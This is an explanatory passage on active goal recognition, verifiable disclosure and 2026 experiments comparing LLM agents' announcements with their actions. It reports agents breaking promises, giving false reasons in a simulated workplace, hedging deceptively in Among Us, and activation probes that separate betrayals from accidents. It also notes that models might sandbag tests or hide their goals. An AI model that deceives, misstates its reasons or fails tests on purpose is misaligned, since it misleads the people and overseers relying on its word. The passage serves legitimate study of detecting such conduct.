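In active goal recognition, the observer's own actions affect what it sees. The observer might move a camera, or do something that agents with different goals would respond to differently. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) credits Shvo and McIlraith (2020) with the first formal statement of the problem. Their observer looks for evidence that rules out possible goals. The same paper describes 2021 work by Gall, Ruml and Keren in which the observer changes the environment to make the agent reveal its goal sooner.

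Gathering evidence takes time and effort that the observer could spend on other tasks. In *Active Goal Recognition*, Amato and Baisero (2019) therefore plan the observer's investigation together with those tasks, so that the observer looks for more evidence only when the answer justifies the time and effort.

Row's research game shows how to work out what a test is worth. Row thinks there is a 0.4 probability that Column is a collaborator, who will work on problem C, and a 0.6 probability that Column is a rival, who will work on problem D. Without more evidence, Row chooses D and gets 0.6 on average. Suppose Row first shares notes that are useful only for C, and that 80% of collaborators but only 20% of rivals would follow them up within a week.

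If Column follows them up, the probability of a collaborator rises to 0.73 and Row chooses C. Otherwise it falls to 0.14 and Row chooses D. Row's average payoff is then

$$\underbrace{0.4 \times 0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.2 \times (-0.1)}_{\text{Column follows up}} + \underbrace{0.6 \times 0.8 \times 1}_{\text{Column does not}} \approx 0.79$$

The test is worth running if it costs Row less than about 0.19.

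The test doesn't need Column's cooperation, but Column mustn't recognise it too easily. If rivals realise why Row is sharing the notes, more of them will follow the notes up. Once more than about 48% do, even a follow-up leaves Row's probability below the 0.52 needed to choose C, so the test no longer helps Row decide. As with any costly signal, a test that rivals recognise can still work if they would lose more by passing it than they would gain from Row's trust.

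Tests can also do damage, since some of the types that Albrecht and colleagues describe might respond to a single trial defection by defecting forever.

### Proof, and what silence means

Sometimes an agent can prove what it says. Suppose Column keeps a diary that it can show or withhold but can't forge. The diary records what share of the month Column has set aside for problem C, and the share is equally likely to be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The higher Row thinks the share is, the more help Row gives.

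If Row could learn nothing from a shut diary, Row would assume 50% whenever Column kept it shut. A Column with 75% or 100% would then do better by opening it. Row would realise this and take a shut diary to mean 0, 25 or 50%, an average of 25%. A Column with 50% would then open the diary too, which lowers the average for a shut diary to 12.5%, so a Column with 25% would do the same. Only a Column with nothing set aside has no reason to open the diary, so Row can take a shut diary to mean 0%.

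Economists call this unravelling. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, trace it to 1981 papers by Grossman and by Milgrom. The result is valuable to an observer because an agent that wants to mislead gains nothing by refusing to answer. But it can fail for several reasons.

If opening the diary harms Column as much as a 15-percentage-point rise in Row's estimate would benefit it, a Column with 25% set aside stays silent, because disclosure would raise the estimate by only 12.5 points. Row then can't tell this Column from one with nothing set aside.

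The observer may also be unsure whether the agent has any proof. Suppose Row thinks Column has a 0.8 probability of being a collaborator, but only half of all collaborators keep a diary. If those who have one show it, silence lowers the probability to 0.67, which is still high enough for Row to cooperate. Rivals can therefore pass as collaborators who have no diary. Row would stop cooperating with a silent Column only if at least about 73% of collaborators kept a diary.

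An honest agent may have reasons to keep the observer uninformed. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases in which the observer would use what it learned to set harsher terms. If a buyer proves that an object is worth $100 to them, the seller may charge them $100. The paper finds that in some equilibria an agent can be worse off with evidence than without it.

Agents can also disclose true information selectively, choosing what to reveal for its effect on others. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) considers a cautious player A, who chooses the branch of a game with the best guaranteed payoff. Player B truthfully commits to a particular reply if A goes left. A then goes left instead of right, which raises B's payoff from 2 to 3.

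Disclosure may also expose something else the agent needs to hide. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example in which two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 proposes how to split it, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak, and also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 won't attack the weak point while it has to guess where it is, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Inspectors could confirm that country 2's army is strong, but they would also find the weak point.

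Suppose the territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and country 2 wins with a probability of 0.8 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A strong country 2 expects 0.7 from a war and a weak one expects 0.2. If country 1 thinks the probability that country 2 is strong is only 0.2, it does best by offering 0.2 and accepting the risk of war. A strong country 2 rejects the offer and fights. Allowing inspections would raise the offer to 0.7, no more than it expects from fighting, and would leave it open to a surprise attack. It therefore keeps the inspectors out, as a weak country might.

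### Disclosure with conditions attached

Country 2 could safely admit the inspectors if country 1 were bound not to exploit what they found. DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that can arrange this by acting through computer programs. Each program can read the other and make its disclosures and actions depend on what the other would do. Country 2's program could reveal everything to a program committed to a fair split and no surprise attack, and nothing to any other. With the numbers above, the countries could agree on 0.8 for a strong country 2 and 0.2 for country 1, which leaves each 0.1 better off than war would.

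They prove that such agents can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could expect if the others withheld their information and punished it. These outcomes include efficient trades that bargaining rules relying on unverified reports cannot achieve. Punishment works because an agent that deviates from the equilibrium doesn't see the others' private information.

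Two programs that each simulate the other before acting could go on doing so forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having each program disclose and cooperate unconditionally with a small probability $\epsilon$, using a shared random signal so that copies of the program do so together. Otherwise, the program cooperates only if it finds that the other would disclose and cooperate in return. This makes the programs slightly exploitable, but a program that cheats can gain at most $(1-\epsilon)^{-2} - 1$ times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of it if $\epsilon$ is 1%.

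Both sides have to take part, but neither has to be well-meaning. An agent that wants to mislead can't disclose a false type, and if it discloses nothing, it gets no information or cooperation. This all assumes that disclosures can be verified. Goals are hard to verify because neither Column's diary nor its past results can rule out a later change of plan.

Programs might do better, since their future behaviour depends on code that others can inspect. But an agent would have to show that it runs the code it shares, and that code might reveal private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest, as one remedy, a sealed environment in which copies of the agents read each other's code in full. The copies may report only what each agent's program has agreed to disclose, and if one tries to send out more, the environment deletes everything inside it.

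DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems were transparent enough for this. They also warned that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, where an agent from another developer might not be able to read them. Two such agents could each be willing to keep an agreement but have no way to check that the other is willing too.

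## Language-model agents: declared intentions and actual conduct

An observer who can't read an agent's commitments from its parameters can still compare what the agent said it would do with what it did. Language models suit this comparison because researchers can put the same model in the same situation hundreds of times and keep everything it writes. Several groups made such comparisons in 2026, with the models as the agents being observed rather than as recognisers.

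### Plan, announcement and action

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, reported in July 2026 on groups of five agents that played one of six games for ten rounds. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick. Each round had three stages:

1. Each agent privately wrote down the action it intended, what it would say in public and how it would react to the others.
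2. The agents announced their intended actions in turn, and each heard the announcements before its own.
3. Each agent saw all the announcements and then privately chose its action.

The agents did not have to do what they announced. After each round they saw everyone's announcement, action and payoff, and rated their trust in each of the others from 1 to 5. They got these ratings back when they planned the next round. The experiment included 20 runs for each of 126 combinations of game and models, which produced about 126,000 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round).

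The table shows how often agents departed from their announcements when all five ran on the same model.

| Game | What makes it hard | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Diners split the bill equally, so an expensive dish costs the others money | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar | Going out is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
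| Tragedy of the Commons | The lake collapses if the group catches more than 15 fish | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Somebody must give up a small gain or everyone loses heavily | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public Goods | Everyone shares the pool, including those who put nothing in | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest Link | The reward depends on whoever makes the least effort | 15% | 0% | 25% |

How often each model broke its announcements depended on the game. The rate ranged from 0% to 61.9% for Claude and from about 10% to 98.6% for Llama, so an observer who measures a model's honesty in one game can't assume it will be the same in another. These rates count even small differences as broken announcements, such as announcing three fish and catching two.

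Claude's perfect record came in the Weakest Link, a game where nonbinding announcements can be credible. An agent that plans to make a full effort wants the others to believe it, because they will then find a full effort worthwhile too. The Claude agents announced full effort, made it in every round, and earned the maximum of $5 each.

Across these single-model groups, about 79% of the broken announcements already differed from the agent's private plan. Shi and colleagues call such cases premeditated. In the Diner's Dilemma the share was at least 98% for all three models, but for GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma it was 4.5%. When GPT broke an announcement in that game, it had usually announced its actual plan and then changed course after hearing the others. Such a change can be sensible, for instance if three others have already offered to volunteer.

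The instructions may have raised these rates. They told agents to maximise their own outcome and asked separately for the planned action and the planned announcement, which suggests that the two could differ.

### Honesty without cooperation

Some agents kept their word more often as the game went on. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in each later round. Their payoffs hardly changed, because they ordered the expensive dish throughout and just stopped announcing the cheap one. Their ratings of how much they trusted each other rose from 1.0 to about 2.9, so the ratings tracked how well announcements predicted actions rather than how well the agents treated each other.

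In Public Goods, GPT and Claude agents both began by breaking nearly every announcement and ended by breaking fewer than one in ten. The last-round payoffs imply that Claude agents were then contributing about two of their five tokens each, and GPT agents almost none. An observer who looked only at how often agents kept their announcements would have rated the two models about the same.

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, by contrast, GPT broke more of its announcements over time, from 10% in the first round to about a third from the fourth round on. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to exploit the others' willingness to volunteer. If so, the strategy didn't work very well, since the average payoff fell from −$0.12 in the first round to −$1.53 in the last. That can only happen if groups often had no volunteer.

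### When a broken announcement does no harm

In the Diner's Dilemma, diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish costs $8 and gives $10 worth of enjoyment, while the cheap one costs $2 and gives $5 worth. With five diners, a diner gains $3.80 by switching to the expensive dish, whatever the others order. But each diner gains $2 if everyone orders the expensive dish, compared with $3 if everyone orders the cheap one.

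GPT and Llama agents both broke almost every announcement they made in this game. GPT agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and gained $2.00 each. Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and gained $2.99. The Llama agents cooperated almost perfectly while giving each other an average trust rating of 1.07, close to the lowest possible. In this case an observer would have learned far more from past orders than from the announcements.

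Judging harm requires knowing who gains and who loses from each departure. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) examined this in nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The study used the same six games but only a single round. It assigned the announcements, so every model faced the same choices. Each model was told what it had supposedly announced and what the others had announced, and then chose its action.

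The models departed from the assigned announcement in 56.6% of cases on average. The researchers classified each departure by its effects, assuming that the others would do as they had announced:

| Effect of the departure | How often models took such an opportunity |
|---|---|
| Helps the agent and doesn't harm the group | 72.9% |
| Helps the agent and harms the group | 38.4% |
| Doesn't help the agent but helps the group | 27.7% |
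| Helps neither | 19.3% |

If two agents have announced that they will volunteer, for example, one can withdraw and gain $1 without costing anyone anything. Models took such harmless opportunities almost twice as often as selfish ones. But the mix of opportunities depends on the game. In the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, whenever an agent gains by departing from its announced action, the group loses, so a model can do well for itself only by departing selfishly or by having announced the selfish action.

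Since the models hadn't chosen these announcements, departing from one counts as breaking a promise only in a weak sense. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that ignores an assigned commitment would probably ignore its own as well. That doesn't follow, because a model that writes its own announcement can choose one it intends to keep. In the ten-round experiment, models did write their own announcements and still broke about half of them on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with the one for assigned announcements, because the models and instructions were different.

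### Groups that mix different models

Companies may well combine agents from several developers, so it matters whether those agents treat announcements in the same way. The July experiment tested this by placing one or two agents of one model among agents of another. These are the average payoffs per round in the Diner's Dilemma:

| Group | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama announcing first, four GPT | $0.82 | $2.37 |
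| One Llama announcing last, four GPT | $0.23 | $2.68 |
| One Llama announcing first, four Claude | $0.02 | $2.62 |
| One Llama announcing last, four Claude | −$0.10 | $2.67 |
| One Claude, four GPT | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Two Llama, three GPT | $4.38 | $1.53 |

Shi and colleagues attribute the first four rows to differences in how the models interpret announcements. Llama seems to treat them as binding, so when the others announce the cheap dish, Llama orders it too. GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding and order the expensive dish regardless. In the worst case, Llama is the only one to order the cheap dish and loses $1.80, while each of the others gains $3.20. Llama did worse when it announced last, which fits this account because it had then received four misleading announcements before making its own. The gap was present in the first round and remained in the tenth.

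Trust in announcements can't explain the results from groups made up only of Llama agents, where everyone announced the expensive dish and nearly everyone ordered the cheap one. Llama may tend to order the cheap dish whatever the other agents announce, in which case it would lose to GPT and Claude even if nobody announced anything. The last row of the table fits neither explanation, since two Llama agents came out well ahead of three GPT agents.

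A gap in payoffs also needn't mean that one agent exploited another. In the El Farol Bar game, a Claude agent that played with four Llama agents and announced first earned $7.40 per round, while they earned about $0.04. The Llama agents mostly stayed at home, which pays nothing, so Claude had the bar to itself and took nothing from them.

Tests of one model alone probably wouldn't have predicted these results. Llama agents did better than any others in the Diner's Dilemma when they played among themselves, but a single Llama agent did worst in a mixed group. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend testing the actual combination of models before using it.

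### Threats, diversions and betrayals

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, June 2026) used a game of resources and war to distinguish agents that announced an attack but did not carry it out from agents that promised peace and then attacked. Both declarations are false, but the second does the agent's neighbour much more harm. Twenty agents running on GPT-5-mini built up industry and armies for up to 40 turns while using up a shared biosphere. Each turn, they could declare whom they would attack next, if anyone.

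The researchers compared about 18,700 declarations with what the agents did on the following turn. They found that 44% of the declarations were false when agents had no permission to lie, and 65% were false when the instructions allowed lying. Most false declarations were either bluffs, in which the agent threatened an attack and didn't make one, or diversions, in which it attacked a different target. Permission to lie raised diversions from 17% to 34% of all declarations. Promises of peace followed by an attack made up only 0.4% to 2%.

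That last figure is the share of all declarations, including threats, that were broken promises of peace. A neighbour deciding whether to disarm needs a different figure, the share of peace promises that were broken. If only 5% of declarations promised peace, for instance, a betrayal rate of 2% would mean that agents broke two in five of those promises.

The comparison also counts every change of plan as a lie. An agent might declare an attack in good faith, then call it off because its target had built up a larger army. So 44% is an upper limit on how often agents said something they didn't mean, at least for declarations about whom they would attack.

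Although many declarations were false, they still cut the share of runs that ended in extinction from 40% to 7%. But attacks rose slightly, and the average share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%, so the benefit went to a core group of survivors. Showing agents a record of their neighbours' past honesty made broken promises of peace rarer but left the overall rate of false declarations about the same.

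### False reasons and vague answers

None of these comparisons would detect an agent that does what it says it will do but misstates why. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, November 2026) tests for this. Four employees of a simulated company leave their personal agents to divide up the team's work on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Alice and Carol have both told colleagues in confidence that they refuse to work with Bob, who has harassed them, but one of them has to take the task that Bob is on. Another agent chairs the discussion and keeps asking for concrete reasons.

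Alice's agent could admit the real reason, make one up, refuse to give one, or accept the task with Bob. Nobody told the agents to deceive, and their only instruction about the work was to handle it. In the main test, which used seven open-weight models, 135 of 140 agents tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of those gave a false or misleading reason. Some claimed that Alice was better suited to the other task, although she had written in her own messages that she was unprepared for it. Others presented a true consideration as the deciding one when it was not.

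The result depended a good deal on what the agents believed they had to protect. Without any instruction about confidentiality, 71% of agents revealed the preference. A general instruction reduced this to 29% and a strict one to 1%. The figure of 107 in 135 shows that models will deceive people in an ordinary task if honesty gets in the way of something else they are trying to do. It isn't an estimate of how often office assistants deceive people, because Taraz and colleagues deliberately removed easier alternatives, such as handing the task to another colleague.

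Goal recognition wouldn't have helped the other agents much here, because Alice's agent would claim the second task whether she was well suited to it or wanted to avoid Bob. The researchers could expose the false reasons only because they had written the calendars and private messages themselves.

A vague agent is even harder to catch, because comparing its words with its actions reveals no contradiction if it never makes a checkable statement. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us* with Llama 3.2 agents as the players. In the game, hidden impostors try to eliminate the rest of the crew without being voted out. The agents deceived mostly by hedging and making ambiguous statements, and rarely told outright falsehoods. Social pressure increased deception, but deception was not reliably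 linked to winning.

### Telling a broken promise from an accident

Observers can also misjudge an honest agent whose action went wrong. In November 2026, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube studied this in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* by adding accidents to a 30-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each time an agent chose a move, the game had a 10% chance of carrying out the opposite one. All agents ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, and each had one of three hidden roles. Neutral agents aimed only for a high payoff, benevolent agents were instructed not to take advantage of anyone, and deceptive agents were instructed to mislead.

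After promising to cooperate, the deceptive agents chose to defect 83% of the time, compared with 1% for the neutral agents and 0% for the benevolent ones. The deceptive agents were following orders, so these rates don't measure how often the model would deceive without such orders. They can still be used to calculate how strongly a broken promise indicates a deceptive agent. Allowing for accidents, a partner would see a neutral agent break about 11% of its promises and a deceptive one about 76%. One broken promise therefore multiplies the odds that an agent is deceptive by about seven. If one agent in ten is deceptive, the probability that a given agent is deceptive rises from 10% to 44% after one broken promise and 85% after two.

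The researchers then tested whether anything in the model distinguished the deceptive agents' planned betrayals from their accidents. They trained simple classifiers on different kinds of evidence and scored each by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen planned betrayal above a randomly chosen accident. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Evidence | AUC |
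|---|---|
| The model's internal activations | 1.00 |
| Facts from the prompt, such as the role and recent moves | 0.76 |
| The text of the message | 0.65 |
| The agent's private reasoning | 0.50 |

The network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, separated the two kinds of case completely, while the messages were only slightly better than guessing. However, only 25 of the 1,261 rounds compared were accidents, so the lower scores are imprecise. The researchers give a range of 0.51 to 0.77 for the message text.

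The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers recorded the activations while the model was stating its chosen move. The model stated "defect" in a planned betrayal and "cooperate" in an accident, where the game reversed the move afterwards. The classifier may therefore have learned to read which word the model was about to write. That would help an observer who wants to excuse accidents, but it wouldn't show that the classifier had found an intention to deceive. A better test would use activations from when the model wrote its promise.

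In any case, only someone who runs the model can look at its activations. The other player in the game sees messages and moves.

Lying benefited agents in some games but not in others. In the two-player game, partners stopped cooperating with a deceptive agent. It scored 1.69 points per round with a neutral partner, compared with 2.33 for a neutral agent with a neutral partner. In a four-player game where agents either cleaned up a shared resource or harvested it, players could not exclude someone who never cleaned. A deceptive agent playing with three benevolent ones scored 7.13 points per round to their 1.38. Without messages, the gap was much smaller, at 3.76 to 2.14.

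### Do written plans show what a model intends?

Most of these experiments face the objection that a private plan is more text from the same model, and a different process may produce the model's actions. Shi and colleagues accept this objection and describe their figures as self-reported premeditation rather than verified intent.

Their data allow a partial check, since in the games with only two actions one can calculate how often an action matched the private plan and how often it matched the public announcement. Each cell below gives the two percentages in that order.

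| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 99.9 and 3.3 | 99.5 and 73.3 | 99.4 and 1.6 |
| El Farol Bar | 61.5 and 50.7 | 68.4 and 63.4 | 100 and 1.4 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 53.7 and 70.8 | 64.4 and 38.1 | 90.5 and 34.3 |

In the Diner's Dilemma, the private plan predicted the action almost perfectly. For GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma, the private plan predicted the action hardly better than chance, and the public announcement was the better predictor. Written plans are therefore informative in some cases but not reliable in all of them. Even where plans predicted actions well, the agents might have followed them because the prompt showed each agent its own plan again just before it acted.

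Other results point to gaps between what models write and what they do. In the Gemma experiment, a classifier couldn't distinguish betrayals from accidents at all using private reasoning, but it only counted words and pairs of words, and a careful reader might have found more. In the one-shot study, Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate 20,428 departures for signs that the model knew it was breaking its announcement. For most of the nine models, most explanations showed little or no awareness. They conclude that the models were mainly maximising payoffs without reflecting on the promise. But the prompt asked for only brief reasoning about a promise that the model had never made, so a model's failure to mention the promise is weak evidence that it didn't consider it.

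People usually call a statement a lie when the speaker believes one thing and wants the hearer to believe another. Bhandary and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any mismatch between a declaration and the next action. Taraz and colleagues are more careful and don't claim to have found lies. They say that an agent deceives if it systematically tries to bring about a false belief, whether or not it has any intention in the human sense. They had reason to be cautious, because agents in their test often acknowledged in their reasoning that there was evidence against a claim, but still concluded that the claim wasn't false.

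The narrower language seems right, but the findings are still a concern. Another agent deciding whether to rely on an announcement needs to know how often such announcements come true, not what the speaker intended. Intent matters more for choosing a remedy. A penalty might deter an agent that weighs whether to break a promise, whereas an agent that has lost track of the promise may only need a reminder.

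### From conduct to traits and goals

If a model has stable habits, an observer can use them to build a type, as described earlier. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (September 2026) looked for such habits in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. They collected 345,667 records of agents working on tasks such as programming and research, and analysed a sample of 27,803 from 80 models. They measured 318 features of what agents did and how they wrote, then adjusted for the task and the software that ran the agent. Only 79 features were stable within a task, fairly consistent across tasks and different enough between models to tell the models apart.

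The researchers reduced these features to six traits, which they named planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. A planful agent, for example, says what it will do next at almost every step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 scored highest on this trait and GPT-5.1 lowest. Planfulness could help plan recognition, because it gives an observer more stated steps to check.

The average absolute correlation between the models' answers to a standard personality questionnaire and the six traits was only 0.11. Self-described extraversion and energetic conduct, which should be related, correlated at 0.07. In people, matched traits and behaviour correlate at around 0.30, which isn't high either.

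An observer should be wary of applying an old profile to a new model, since newer models scored considerably lower on the responsible and energetic traits. The traits also describe a style of working, so two agents with opposite goals could plan equally carefully.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues told GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a marked square on grids of different sizes, with a full view of the walls, and compared each step with the best one available. The model's steps were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest grids, 79% on the largest and 67% on the most maze-like. The goal was the same throughout, so these failures reflect limited ability, and a cost-based observer who took each wasted step as evidence of another goal would have been wrong.

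Objects in the grid also drew the agent off course. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong steps led towards it. Given two equally short routes, it took the one with the key 67% of the time. This matters to an observer trying to tell whether an agent wants the key or only the exit. If an agent that wanted the key would always take the route with the key, seeing an agent take that route multiplies the odds that it wants the key by only 1.5. An observer who assumed that agents wanting only the exit choose evenly between equal routes would have multiplied those odds by 2.

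Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from games that keys mean progress. The model could also be described as having a weak second goal of collecting keys. Its conduct on these grids fits both descriptions, and in general an agent's behaviour isn't enough to distinguish what it wants from how it plans.

They therefore also looked inside the model. They trained a network to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations, and recovered a blurred map that usually placed the agent and its goal within about two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the agent's wrong steps on the real grid would have been correct on this map. An agent that makes such a mistake is pursuing its goal with an inaccurate map of the grid. Some of these steps must be correct on the map by chance, because there are only four possible moves.

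The researchers also altered activations to move the agent or the goal on the map, trying to show that the map guides the agent. This changed the agent's choices only when they altered every layer at once, so it is still unclear whether the model uses the decoded map to choose its actions.

Declared goals are hardest to check when a model has reason to hide its objective. Arghal and colleagues point out that such a model could behave just as its overseers want, or fail a test on purpose, for as long as that served its objective. Their own agent had no reason to hide its one goal, which they had written into its instructions, and they knew what to look for when they searched its activations.
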